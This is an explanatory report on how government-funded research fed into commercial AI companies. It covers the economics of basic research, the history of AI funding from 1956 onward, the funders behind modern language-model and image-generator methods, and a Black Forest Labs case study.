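# Publicly funded research and private AI start-ups: how public money reaches commercial AI, and what the evidence shows

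## What it means for an AI company to come from public research

Governments fund much of the research at universities, and private companies turn some of it into products. In artificial intelligence, many methods, data sets, software tools and trained people have moved from publicly funded laboratories to private firms, a few of which investors now value in the billions of dollars. People disagree about how much these firms owe to public funding and whether they owe anything in return.

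The German company Black Forest Labs grew out of publicly funded research. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described a way to generate images with less computing power. Four of its five authors worked at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, and the paper acknowledges funding from a German economics ministry project on safe AI for automated driving and a grant from the German Research Foundation. Rombach and Blattmann then joined the British company Stability AI, where they helped to build the image generator Stable Diffusion, and in 2024 they founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg. Germany Trade & Invest's *From The Forest to The Stratosphere* lists two more of the paper's authors among the founders. Late in 2025 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

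In this report, public funding means money from governments or their agencies. Money from charities and companies does not count, even when a university spends it. Basic research is work done to understand something, with no particular product in mind. A spillover is a benefit of research that reaches people or firms who did not pay for it. A start-up is a young company that its founders want to grow fast, usually with outside investors' money. A spin-out is a start-up that builds on a university's research. The university usually licenses an invention to the company (permits its use on agreed terms) or holds equity (a share of ownership).

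Black Forest Labs is a start-up, but it is less clearly a spin-out, because its founders came by way of another company and the university team had already put its trained models online for others to reuse.

### Why governments pay for research at all

The usual economic answer goes back to two papers by economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) both concluded that firms left to themselves will do too little research, especially basic research.

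Nelson's reason was that nobody knows in advance where a basic discovery will turn out to be useful. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes the key sentence, "Successful basic research projects very often have practical value in many fields." A firm that works in one field can use only a small part of that value. A firm with many product lines can use more, which is why the chemical company Du Pont let Wallace Carothers freely explore a new branch of chemistry, work that led to nylon. *Back to Basics* also found that French firms working in more industries between 2000 and 2006 spent a larger share of their research money on basic research. The German ministry's project fits Nelson's point rather well, since the money was for safer cars and some of it ended up supporting an image generator.

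Arrow treated an invention as a piece of information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge its value until he knows it, and by then he has it for free. Any buyer can also copy it at almost no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might, with effort, make every user of that metal pay, but the discoverer could hardly charge another inventor who hears the news and starts testing related metals. Basic research is used mainly in further research, so this problem affects it most.

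Risk further discourages firms from paying for research. Research often fails, and it makes no sense for an insurer to cover the failure, because a fully insured researcher has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect remedy. He also argued that society loses when a firm keeps a discovery to itself, because letting one more person use the information would cost next to nothing. He therefore concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't need to make a profit, should pay for research.

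In an invented example, a company can spend $10 million on a project that will earn it $8 million. Other firms will build on the result, and they and their customers will gain another $17 million. The private return, which counts only what the company gets, is minus 20%. The social return, which counts everyone's gain, is plus 150%, because the $10 million produces $25 million in total. The company will rationally turn the project down, and the country will miss a net gain of $15 million unless a government pays for the project.

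If the company's own earnings were instead $12 million and nothing else changed, it would do the project without public funding. A government that paid for it anyway would only replace money the company would have spent, which economists call crowding out. The social return would rise to 190%, but the public money would have achieved nothing. So a high social return is not, on its own, evidence that public funding made the difference.

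*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) estimates a social return of 140% to 210% on publicly funded research and development outside defence, compared with an earlier estimate of 55% for privately funded R&D in the United States. A study it cites found that small firms that won research grants from the US Department of Energy captured only 25% to 50% of the value their research created, as measured by patents. For defence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens could not determine whether the direct effect on productivity was positive or negative. This gap matters for AI because the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been one of its main public funders.

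All of these figures are rough. Akcigit and colleagues calculated that firms fail to capture 68% of the spillovers from basic research across industries. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2025) cites a later version of the same work for a figure of about 90%. The Federation of American Scientists' *The ROI of R&D* (2026) examines the nearly $150 billion that the US government spends on research and development each year, and the estimates of the return it gives vary widely with the method.

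Critics of the argument include the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank in Washington, which points out that war, rather than a theory of spillovers, pushed the British and American governments into funding science. It says Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, argued for peacetime funding in 1945 because he feared losing the corps of scientists he had recruited. This is a fair point about motives, but it does not affect Arrow's reasoning, which concerns what firms would do without the government, whatever the government's reasons.

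A more damaging objection is that private money would have funded the research anyway. Nelson answered the biomedical researcher Terence Kealey, who held this view, in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Nelson granted that private firms pay for nearly all modern drug development, but argued that they rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' history of government support for computing, similarly argues that open, exploratory research makes companies' own applied research more productive, and that this matters more than any products that come directly from the exploratory work.

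Akcigit and colleagues would narrow the case further. In their model, firms already do too much applied research, so a tax credit for all research worsens the imbalance, and the money does the most good when it goes to basic research. The division between basic and applied research is hard to apply to AI. Nelson admitted in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) that in 1959 he had half believed that basic researchers take no interest in uses. By 2006 he thought that much of what people call basic research starts from a practical puzzle, and he named computer science among the fields that work this way.

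### How close the link is

Governments fund research because private firms underinvest in it. This doesn't explain how the results reach a particular company, and the link between a company "built on public research" and that research can be very strong or very weak.

The tightest link between public research and a company is a licence. A university owns an invention, normally through a patent, and a company signs a contract to use it. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own what they invent with federal money, so the path from grant to product can be traced through documents that give names and dates. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic science. In 2006 he conceded that he had been wrong about the law, but he still thought such patents a bad idea because their holders can stop rival researchers from using the findings.

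The connection is looser when a founder did the research on a public grant, as at Black Forest Labs. Its founders brought what they knew from that research to the company, with or without a contract. But they started the company three years later, and several had worked at Stability AI and the chip company Nvidia in between, so it is just as true that the company was built on private research.

An even looser link to public research is the use of published ideas, data or software. Germany Trade & Invest, a state agency that promotes the country to investors, credits latent diffusion with powering Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, two image generators from American companies. If that is right, the same two German funding sources supported research used in products whose makers did not need to deal with a German university.

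The weakest link between an AI company and public research is hiring. Arrow observed that people who change jobs carry information with them, and the same is true of a graduate student who learns to train neural networks while funded by a public grant and then takes a job in industry. Any AI firm that employs a few people with doctorates probably has this link. The graduate also receives part of the benefit as salary.

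Whether an AI firm was "built on public research" depends on which links to that research count. If only licences count, the description fits some AI companies and leaves out many others. If hiring counts, it fits almost the whole industry, so it tells us little about any one firm. The choice of links can change the results considerably, as a study of US National Institutes of Health grants reported by Fieldhouse and Mertens shows. Within 15 years, about 7% of the grants had a patent that acknowledged them directly, while about 33% had a patent linked to them through citations of earlier work. Anyone who traces AI patents back to public money must also choose which of these links to count.

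A weak link is one that is hard to trace and hard to charge for, but its benefit can still be large. A licence may help one firm a great deal, while a published method helps everyone who reads it. If Arrow was right about information, it is best for everyone to be able to use a discovery freely once it exists.

### Presence, necessity and entitlement

Politicians and economists who say AI came from public research may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

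The modest claim is that some public money supported the research, and documents can settle whether it did. The acknowledgement in the paper by Rombach and colleagues shows that it did for latent diffusion, but not how much of the work the two German funders paid for.

A stronger claim is that the public money was necessary, meaning that the technology would not have come, or would have come later, without it. To judge this claim, one has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and simple comparisons mislead. Jaffe and colleagues report that American cities with a big research university had roughly 4.5 times as many patents per person as other cities in 1970, and more than 7 times as many by 2015. They warn against attributing this gap to the universities. Pleasant weather may have drawn clever people to Silicon Valley, and those people may have built up both the universities and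 the firms. Another approach is to ask companies what they could have done without academic research. Mansfield's *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991) drew on data from 76 firms. At the time, he knew of few detailed studies on the subject, and most of those seemed to be about drugs.

The evidence is mixed on whether latent diffusion would have arrived anyway. Rombach and colleagues compare their model with an earlier system, LSGM, which also ran the image-generation process on compressed data, so other people were already close to the idea. LSGM's developers trained the compressor and the generator together, which required careful balancing. The German team avoided this by training them one after the other, and their model did better on a standard test with pictures of faces. Something like latent diffusion would probably have arrived anyway, perhaps later, perhaps inside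 a company that kept it private, but any answer about a single invention is a guess.

Whether public money was necessary also depends on which funding one imagines removing. Without the driving-safety project, the group might have paid for the same work out of another grant, but it might not have existed at all without public money for German universities. A single grant can be dispensable even if the system of grants is not, and people who argue about necessity are often imagining the removal of different funding.

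Entitlement is the claim that the public is owed something in return, and it does not follow from the other two. A company with a university licence owes whatever the contract says, even if someone else would have made the invention a year later. Every company needs roads and workers who can read, but governments mostly recover the cost of these through taxes and do not ask for equity. Arrow's reasoning also gives an argument against charging, because a fee for using knowledge means that fewer people use it. Defenders of the public's claim can reply that taking a share of a successful firm's profits discourages use far less than an upfront fee that everyone must pay. Proposals to hold such a share in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its people, need an argument of this kind as well as a history of who paid for the research.

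Anyone assessing what the public gains from the research it funds also has to specify which country's public they mean. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues estimate that the United States captures only about half of the productivity gains from its non-defence research, and that the rest goes abroad. German taxpayers helped pay for latent diffusion, but the investors in Black Forest Labs' 2025 round included the American firms Salesforce, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz.

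## Who paid for the founding ideas of AI, 1956 to 2011

Researchers normally thank their funders in their papers, so for many of the older ideas in AI, anyone can check whether public money supported the work. In most cases it did, and in the United States much of it came from the armed forces. The National Academies concluded in 1999 that the concept of AI came from the private sector, but that the field's growth depended largely on public investment. Their account rests mostly on published histories and on interviews with leaders of the main AI centres, which had received much of the money. It therefore helps to compare the account with the papers themselves.

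### The Dartmouth workshop

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, proposed a summer meeting of the few people interested in machine intelligence. He wrote the proposal with Marvin Minsky, another mathematician, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, it contains the first known use of the phrase "artificial intelligence". McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, for $13,500 for two months, and the foundation gave $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, the official in charge, called this "a modest gamble" on a field that he and his colleagues found hard to grasp. Companies paid for their own staff to attend.

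No government agency paid for the 1956 workshop, but the Air Force had paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist, the program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon went there to discuss. Many people regard it as the first successful AI program. It proved theorems in formal logic, using rules of thumb to avoid trying every possible step. Newell worked at RAND, a research institute, and much of the programming took place there on a computer that the Air Force had funded.

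IBM could have advanced the field further on its own. Rochester helped McCarthy develop LISP, a programming language for handling lists of symbols instead of numbers, and the company welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories. But in about 1960, an internal IBM report strongly recommended against broad support for AI, and the company continued little beyond its work on checkers and chess. Nelson and Arrow would have predicted this retreat, and it is some evidence that the field needed public money in the 1960s. However, it was only one firm's decision, and IBM returned to AI in the 1970s through speech recognition.

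### The perceptron

The perceptron is an ancestor of today's neural networks. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. When the output is wrong, it adjusts the weights, so it learns from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Frank Rosenblatt developed the theory at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory under a contract with the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy (Rosenblatt 1958). By 1963 he had a research programme at Cornell University itself, and the title page of his *Collected Technical Papers* (1963) lists a Navy contract and a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

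A perceptron cannot learn some very simple tasks, such as answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed these limits in a 1969 book. They pointed out that an extra layer of units between input and output would remove the problem, but nobody had a dependable rule for training such a layer. Many researchers lost interest in neural networks until the 1980s.

### Large grants to a few universities

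In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research, and AI grew from a handful of small projects into a large field. McCarthy and Minsky had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957 with a verbal promise of "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", plus some graduate students, from a laboratory that relied on military money. A few years later, ARPA was giving MIT's Project MAC $2.3 million a year. The project was mainly about letting many people share one computer, but roughly a third of the money went to AI, with few specific objectives.

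Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh (now Carnegie Mellon University) and Stanford, where McCarthy moved in 1963, received the same kind of support. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) became a fourth centre in 1966, and nine other universities formed a second tier. J.C.R. Licklider, the ARPA office's first head, believed that AI would lead to better systems for commanding troops, but he defined the subject so broadly that researchers could mostly ignore this military purpose for the first ten to fifteen years. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings".

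Several products of this period lasted. LISP needed automatic memory management, which later languages, including Java, adopted. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, began with DENDRAL, a Stanford project that worked out the structure of organic molecules. NASA helped pay for it at first, and DARPA funded it later. DENDRAL's successor, MYCIN, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and was right in 69% of test cases, about as often as human experts, according to Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*.

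Modern chatbots use very little of this work, since they learn from data instead of following rules written by experts. The perceptron is a much closer ancestor, and the Navy funded it under a contract outside the ARPA centres. On this evidence, ARPA's largest contribution may have been to build the field, by paying for the laboratories and for many of the students who later took AI to other universities and into companies.

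### Speech recognition

ARPA set much tighter goals for its speech research. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then headed the computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that could understand continuous speech. He did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who thought the task impossible. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, reduced this to 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room.

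In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came close to meeting these goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled at the start exactly how to test the systems. Some researchers and managers at the agency believed the programme had failed, and DARPA dropped the second five years that Roberts had planned.

One idea from the programme that turned out to be very valuable was to recognise speech with hidden Markov models, which James Baker did as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. These models treat speech as a chain of unseen steps, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. The program searches for the words most likely to have produced the recording, without using rules of grammar. Part of the mathematics came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that works for the Pentagon.

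Baker took a job at IBM in 1975, and IBM kept working on speech after DARPA, the main public funder, stopped funding it. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed n-gram models, which estimate how likely a word is from the few words before it. Today's language models, AI systems trained to predict text, make the same kind of estimate from far more context. A private company therefore paid for an important part of the early work behind them, although Baker's training had come out of DARPA's programme.

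DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984. This time its managers agreed on the tests with the researchers in advance. Every year the agency and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, gave all participants the same tasks and recordings, then compared the results. Groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. All the participants could see which methods worked best, and they quickly adopted them.

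The National Academies report that these contests moved good techniques into products fast but may also have narrowed the range of methods people tried. This seems a drawback, because hidden Markov models were themselves an outsider's method at Carnegie Mellon, and a yearly contest in 1972 might well have discouraged a student from trying them. But shared tests also let a government agency help companies it was not paying, a spillover that does not appear in contracts or patents.

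### When the money stopped

Public funding for AI was much less steady than the successes suggest. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" military use. The Pentagon handed some of its basic computing programmes to NSF. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford kept most of their DARPA money but had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

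Support for AI fell more sharply in Britain and recovered only in the 1980s. The fall followed a 1973 report by Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, whom the Science Research Council had asked to assess the field. He concluded that its successes really belonged to older disciplines, and he was especially critical of robotics. His report also led the Pentagon to set up its own review, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. Historians disagree about how much the report mattered in America. One account credits Lighthill with considerably sharpening the field's focus, while the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that "it didn't affect this country".

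The next disappointment followed a large increase in funding. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The programme was to produce an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle and a system to manage air battles for the Navy. About 60% of the money went to industry, and most of the main contractors in software and AI were established defence firms. Total federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

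The contractors had trouble meeting their targets, either because the AI did not work well enough or because it did not fit into larger systems. A small industry selling expensive computers that ran LISP collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Customers also found that expert systems broke down when circumstances changed slightly. By the end of the 1980s the excitement had turned to disappointment, and people in the field began to avoid the term AI.

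Between 1984 and 1988, federal spending on basic AI research nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, even as applied projects grew from 58% to 69% of federal AI spending. These figures fit poorly with the usual story that a boom in applied work starved basic research. DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell later, from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996.

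These episodes weaken the claim that governments are more patient than companies. DARPA ended its speech programme after five years while IBM continued its own, and Britain cut its AI funding on the advice of one mathematician. Having several funders probably helped researchers, since few funders changed their minds at the same time.

### Back-propagation

Back-propagation is the rule that the perceptron's successors had lacked, and companies still use it to train their largest models. After the network makes a guess, the rule compares it with the right answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. It then changes each connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes several tests. In one, a network learned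 100 facts about the relatives in two invented families, one English and one Italian, and then correctly worked out the four facts left out of its training.

David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams worked at the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton at Carnegie Mellon. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) acknowledges funding from the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation. It also gives the number of the Navy contract, which came from a programme for research on personnel and training. Their later, shorter paper thanks the same two funders. Neither publication mentions DARPA, although Carnegie Mellon was one of its favoured centres.

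The System Development Foundation was a private charity, but its money came from a company that had grown through public contracts. The System Development Corporation began as a division of RAND that built training software for the Air Force, and until 1966 it won Air Force contracts without competing for them. According to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records, 1957-1993* (2001), the Air Force, the tax authorities and California's attorney general all had reservations when this tax-exempt body wanted to become an ordinary business in 1969. Under the compromise, the foundation would own most of the new company, pay the US Treasury $4 million, which was half the company's estimated value, and eventually sell its shares and spend the proceeds on research grants. This was meant to return to taxpayers what government contracts had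 put into the company.

The sale took until 1980, after stock market trouble had ruined three attempts at a public share offering. Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982) put the foundation's gain at more than $60 million. SNAC's archival directory entry, *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)*, says the foundation gave over $11 million in its first year and committed $25 million over the next five. Its trustees liked important projects that other funders would probably turn down, and neural networks fitted that description well in the early 1980s.

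By this report's definition the foundation's grants were not public funding, because a charity made them. But the distinction is slight in this case, which also bears on the argument about what companies owe the public. If the Treasury had kept a half share of the company until the sale, it would have received at least $30 million instead of $4 million, before allowing for inflation, though nobody could have known this in 1969. The money the Treasury missed went into research instead, including some on the method that now trains nearly every commercial AI model.

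Pyati writes in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, an article for the Association of American Universities, that the discoveries of Hinton, Rumelhart and their colleague James McClelland would have been impossible without sustained support from the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and NSF. The article leaves out the System Development Foundation. The credit to NSF has some basis, since Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* reports that NSF and the Navy funded the three men's projects in the late 1970s and early 1980s. "Impossible" is much harder to defend, because Rumelhart and colleagues themselves said that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently discovered versions of back-propagation. Without the Navy contract, back-propagation would almost certainly have appeared anyway, though perhaps without experiments that persuaded so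 many people to use it.

### Three ideas with different funders

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that lead to more reward over time. Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts and his student Richard Sutton developed much of the theory. NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* describes Barto as an NSF-funded researcher, which is true but incomplete. A well-known 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson, in which a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, acknowledges Air Force support. Sutton published another central paper in 1988 while working for the telephone company GTE.

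NSF also takes credit for researchers whose neural networks recognised handwritten numbers in the 1980s, but does not name them. The best-known such network came from Bell Laboratories, where LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten postcodes in 1989. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image, so it does not have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each part. AT&T employed the team, and the US Postal Service supplied the examples.

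Sepp Hochreiter of the Technical University of Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, published long short-term memory in 1997. It helps a network that reads a sequence, such as a sentence, remember information from many steps earlier. The method adds a memory cell and gates that learn when to store information in the cell and when to use it. The paper acknowledges support from the German Research Foundation, which also helped to pay for latent diffusion more than twenty years later.

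Accounts like NSF's are useful records, but agencies publish them partly to defend their budgets. They seldom mention other funders, so adding up every agency's claims would count many ideas two or three times. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation* puts the agency's share at roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at American universities. Private laboratories at IBM and AT&T also produced two of the ideas that later AI companies relied on most. Both companies were large and active in many lines of business, the kind of firm that Nelson expected to do basic research.

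### Why Canada kept paying

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (now called CIFAR) offered him a fellowship that let him continue his research while teaching. The institute had started its first programme, on AI, robotics and society, in 1983. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams* credits it with drawing a small group of neural network researchers to Canada when few others wanted to fund them. The institute also backed LeCun while he was in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and, later, Sutton in Alberta.

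CIFAR is a charity whose core money comes from the federal and provincial governments as well as from individuals, companies and foundations, as Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* explains. In 1992 Hinton's fellowship carried the name of Noranda, a mining company. NSERC, Canada's research council for science and engineering, was a more clearly public funder, and it supported Hinton's work on neural networks from 1986 to 2017. The council funds what it calls discovery research, in which scientists choose their own questions, so Hinton did not have to promise a product or convince a programme manager that neural networks would soon be useful.

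Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a CIFAR fellowship from 1987 to 1998 and again from 2004. In between, he spent three years in London setting up a research unit for the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, so a British charity also supported the work when it was least fashionable. In 2004, back in Toronto, he persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which he led for ten years and whose members included Bengio and LeCun. Its first summer school, held in Toronto in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

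Neither CIFAR nor NSERC gives a total for what it spent on Hinton. Fellowships, meetings and a week-long school must have cost very little compared with DARPA's billion-dollar programme, and they seem to have achieved more for neural networks. This comparison doesn't show that small, long-term grants always work better than large ones, because histories rarely cover the small grants that led nowhere.

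Canada was one of several sources of support that kept neural network research going. *Funding Briefs* in The Scientist reported that DARPA planned a two-year programme of seed grants for neural networks in the late 1980s, after a study by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recommended more funding. Work also continued at Bell Laboratories and in the German-funded research on long short-term memory. Canada's particular contribution was to keep a group of researchers who still believed in neural networks in regular contact after most computer scientists had moved on to other methods.

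The first companies to adopt the methods of Hinton's group used them for speech recognition, a field that DARPA had spent decades organising. In 2010 and 2011 Hinton's students published papers with researchers from Microsoft and IBM on using neural networks to recognise speech. The companies had their own recordings and engineers, and a product that the method could improve, and from then on they paid for a growing part of the work.

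## Who paid for the methods inside today's AI models

Companies were paying for a growing share of neural network research by 2011, but universities kept producing methods that today's commercial models use. One way to see this mix is to look up the first paper on each part of a language model and check where its authors worked and which funders they acknowledged.

Nobody outside the leading companies can identify all the methods inside the newest models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on the field. The methods described here come from the standard design that many developers have published, and a particular product may differ in some of them.

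### The parts of a language model

Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models* traces the training of neural networks to predict the next word back to a 2003 model by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal. Gundersen sees no conceptual difference between that model and the strongest recent ones. The 2003 model had little effect for about ten years, mostly because such networks took weeks to train.

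In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it on graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many small sums at once. In that year's main image-recognition contest, a version of the network left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. All three worked at the University of Toronto. Their paper lists no funder, although NSERC was still supporting Hinton's work. No chatbot contains this network, but it convinced many researchers that large neural networks were worth building.

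Attention came out of machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length and then translated from the list, so they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for every word of the original. Before it writes each new word, their model scores every original word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

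c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the list for the first word of the original, α₁ is its weight, and c is a summary made for only one word of the translation. For example, "the man" becomes "l'homme" in French. Attention lets the model use "man" as well as "the", which it needs to do to produce "l'" rather than "le", "la" or "les".

Attention raised the translation model's score from 17.8 to 26.8 on a standard scale that compares machine translations with human ones. The models with and without attention both learned from sentences of up to 50 words, and each took about five days to train. Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen, and his two co-authors were at the Université de Montréal. They acknowledged support from NSERC, the Canada Research Chairs programme, two publicly supported computing services and CIFAR. Bahdanau also acknowledged support from a company, Planet Intelligent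 Systems.

The Montreal model's small vocabulary was still a serious weakness. It held only 30,000 words in each language, and the model replaced all others with a marker for "unknown". After longer training the model scored 36.2 on sentences without unknown words, slightly better than an established system that translated phrase by phrase. On all sentences it scored only 28.5, while the older system scored 33.3. In 2015 Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at the University of Edinburgh addressed this by splitting rare words into pieces, called subword tokens. The procedure starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Common words end up whole, and rare ones become a few fragments that appear in the training text. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme funded the project, and Samsung's research institute in Poland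 cooperated on it.

The Transformer, the design behind nearly every current language model, came from Google. Earlier models read text one word at a time, so they made poor use of GPUs, which can do many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) dropped this sequential reading and relied on attention to relate the words to one another, which made training much faster. Its acknowledgements name two colleagues and no funder, as one would expect of work by a company's own staff.

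Residual connections let developers stack many layers in a model and still train it well. Each layer adds its result to its input, so it has to learn only a correction, and the error signal can travel back through the whole stack. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections in 2015 for recognising images.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more parameters, text and computing. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in 2020, while Kaplan was also a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They advised putting most of any extra computing into bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and developers changed how they trained their models.

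A model that only predicts text does not work well as an assistant, so developers train it further with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the main model learns by reinforcement to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, applying it at first to simulated robots and video games. OpenAI was still a non-profit then, so a charity paid for part of the work.

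Direct preference optimisation reaches much the same goal with less computation, without the second model or the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely compared with the rejected one. A Stanford team published it in 2023 and acknowledged support from the Office of Naval Research and programmes at the university.

The last part, FlashAttention, makes the calculation faster without changing the answer. Attention compares every word with every other word, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million scores and one of 10,000 words needs about 100 million. The usual method wrote the table of scores to the chip's main memory and read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in small tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. *Not All Attention Is Equal*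 (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as the standard software.

Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, presented the FlashAttention method in *FlashAttention* (2022), which acknowledges support from the National Institutes of Health, NSF, the Army Research Laboratory and the Office of Naval Research. They started from Nvidia's code. Companies also benefited from the method. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) credits an engineer with adding it to PyTorch, the software that most AI developers use, which made it free to any company.

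### The parts of an image generator

Most image generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until the picture is unrecognisable, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, took the idea for diffusion models from physics. They acknowledged support from the Office of Naval Research and several charities, including Khan Academy. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley simplified the training and produced much better pictures. The Office of Naval Research and NSF supported them, and Google supplied computing. Latent diffusion, the German work behind Stable Diffusion, then reduced the computing needed by running the method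 on compressed pictures.

| Part | Purpose | First paper | Authors' employer | Funders acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 image network | Showed that large networks trained on GPUs work | Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | University of Toronto | None named |
| Attention | Finds the relevant words | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | Montréal; Jacobs University Bremen | Canadian public agencies, CIFAR, one company |
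| Subword tokens | Handles rare words | Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015 | University of Edinburgh | European Union; Samsung cooperated |
| Residual connections | Makes deep networks trainable | He and colleagues, 2015 | Microsoft | None named |
| Transformer | Overall design | *Attention Is All You Need*, 2017 | Google | None named |
| Human feedback | Makes answers useful | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI; DeepMind | Employers only |
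| Scaling laws | Guides the use of computing | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI; Johns Hopkins | None named |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention | *FlashAttention*, 2022 | Mostly Stanford | US health, science and military agencies |
| Direct preference optimisation | Cheaper use of human preferences | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Stanford | US Navy; university programmes |
| Diffusion | Generates pictures from noise | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2015 | Stanford; Berkeley | US Navy; charities |
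| Improved diffusion | Better pictures, simpler training | Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020 | Berkeley | US Navy, NSF; Google computing |
| Latent diffusion | Cuts the computing needed | Rombach and colleagues, 2021 | Mostly Munich and Heidelberg | German ministry and research foundation |

### Counting and weighing the parts

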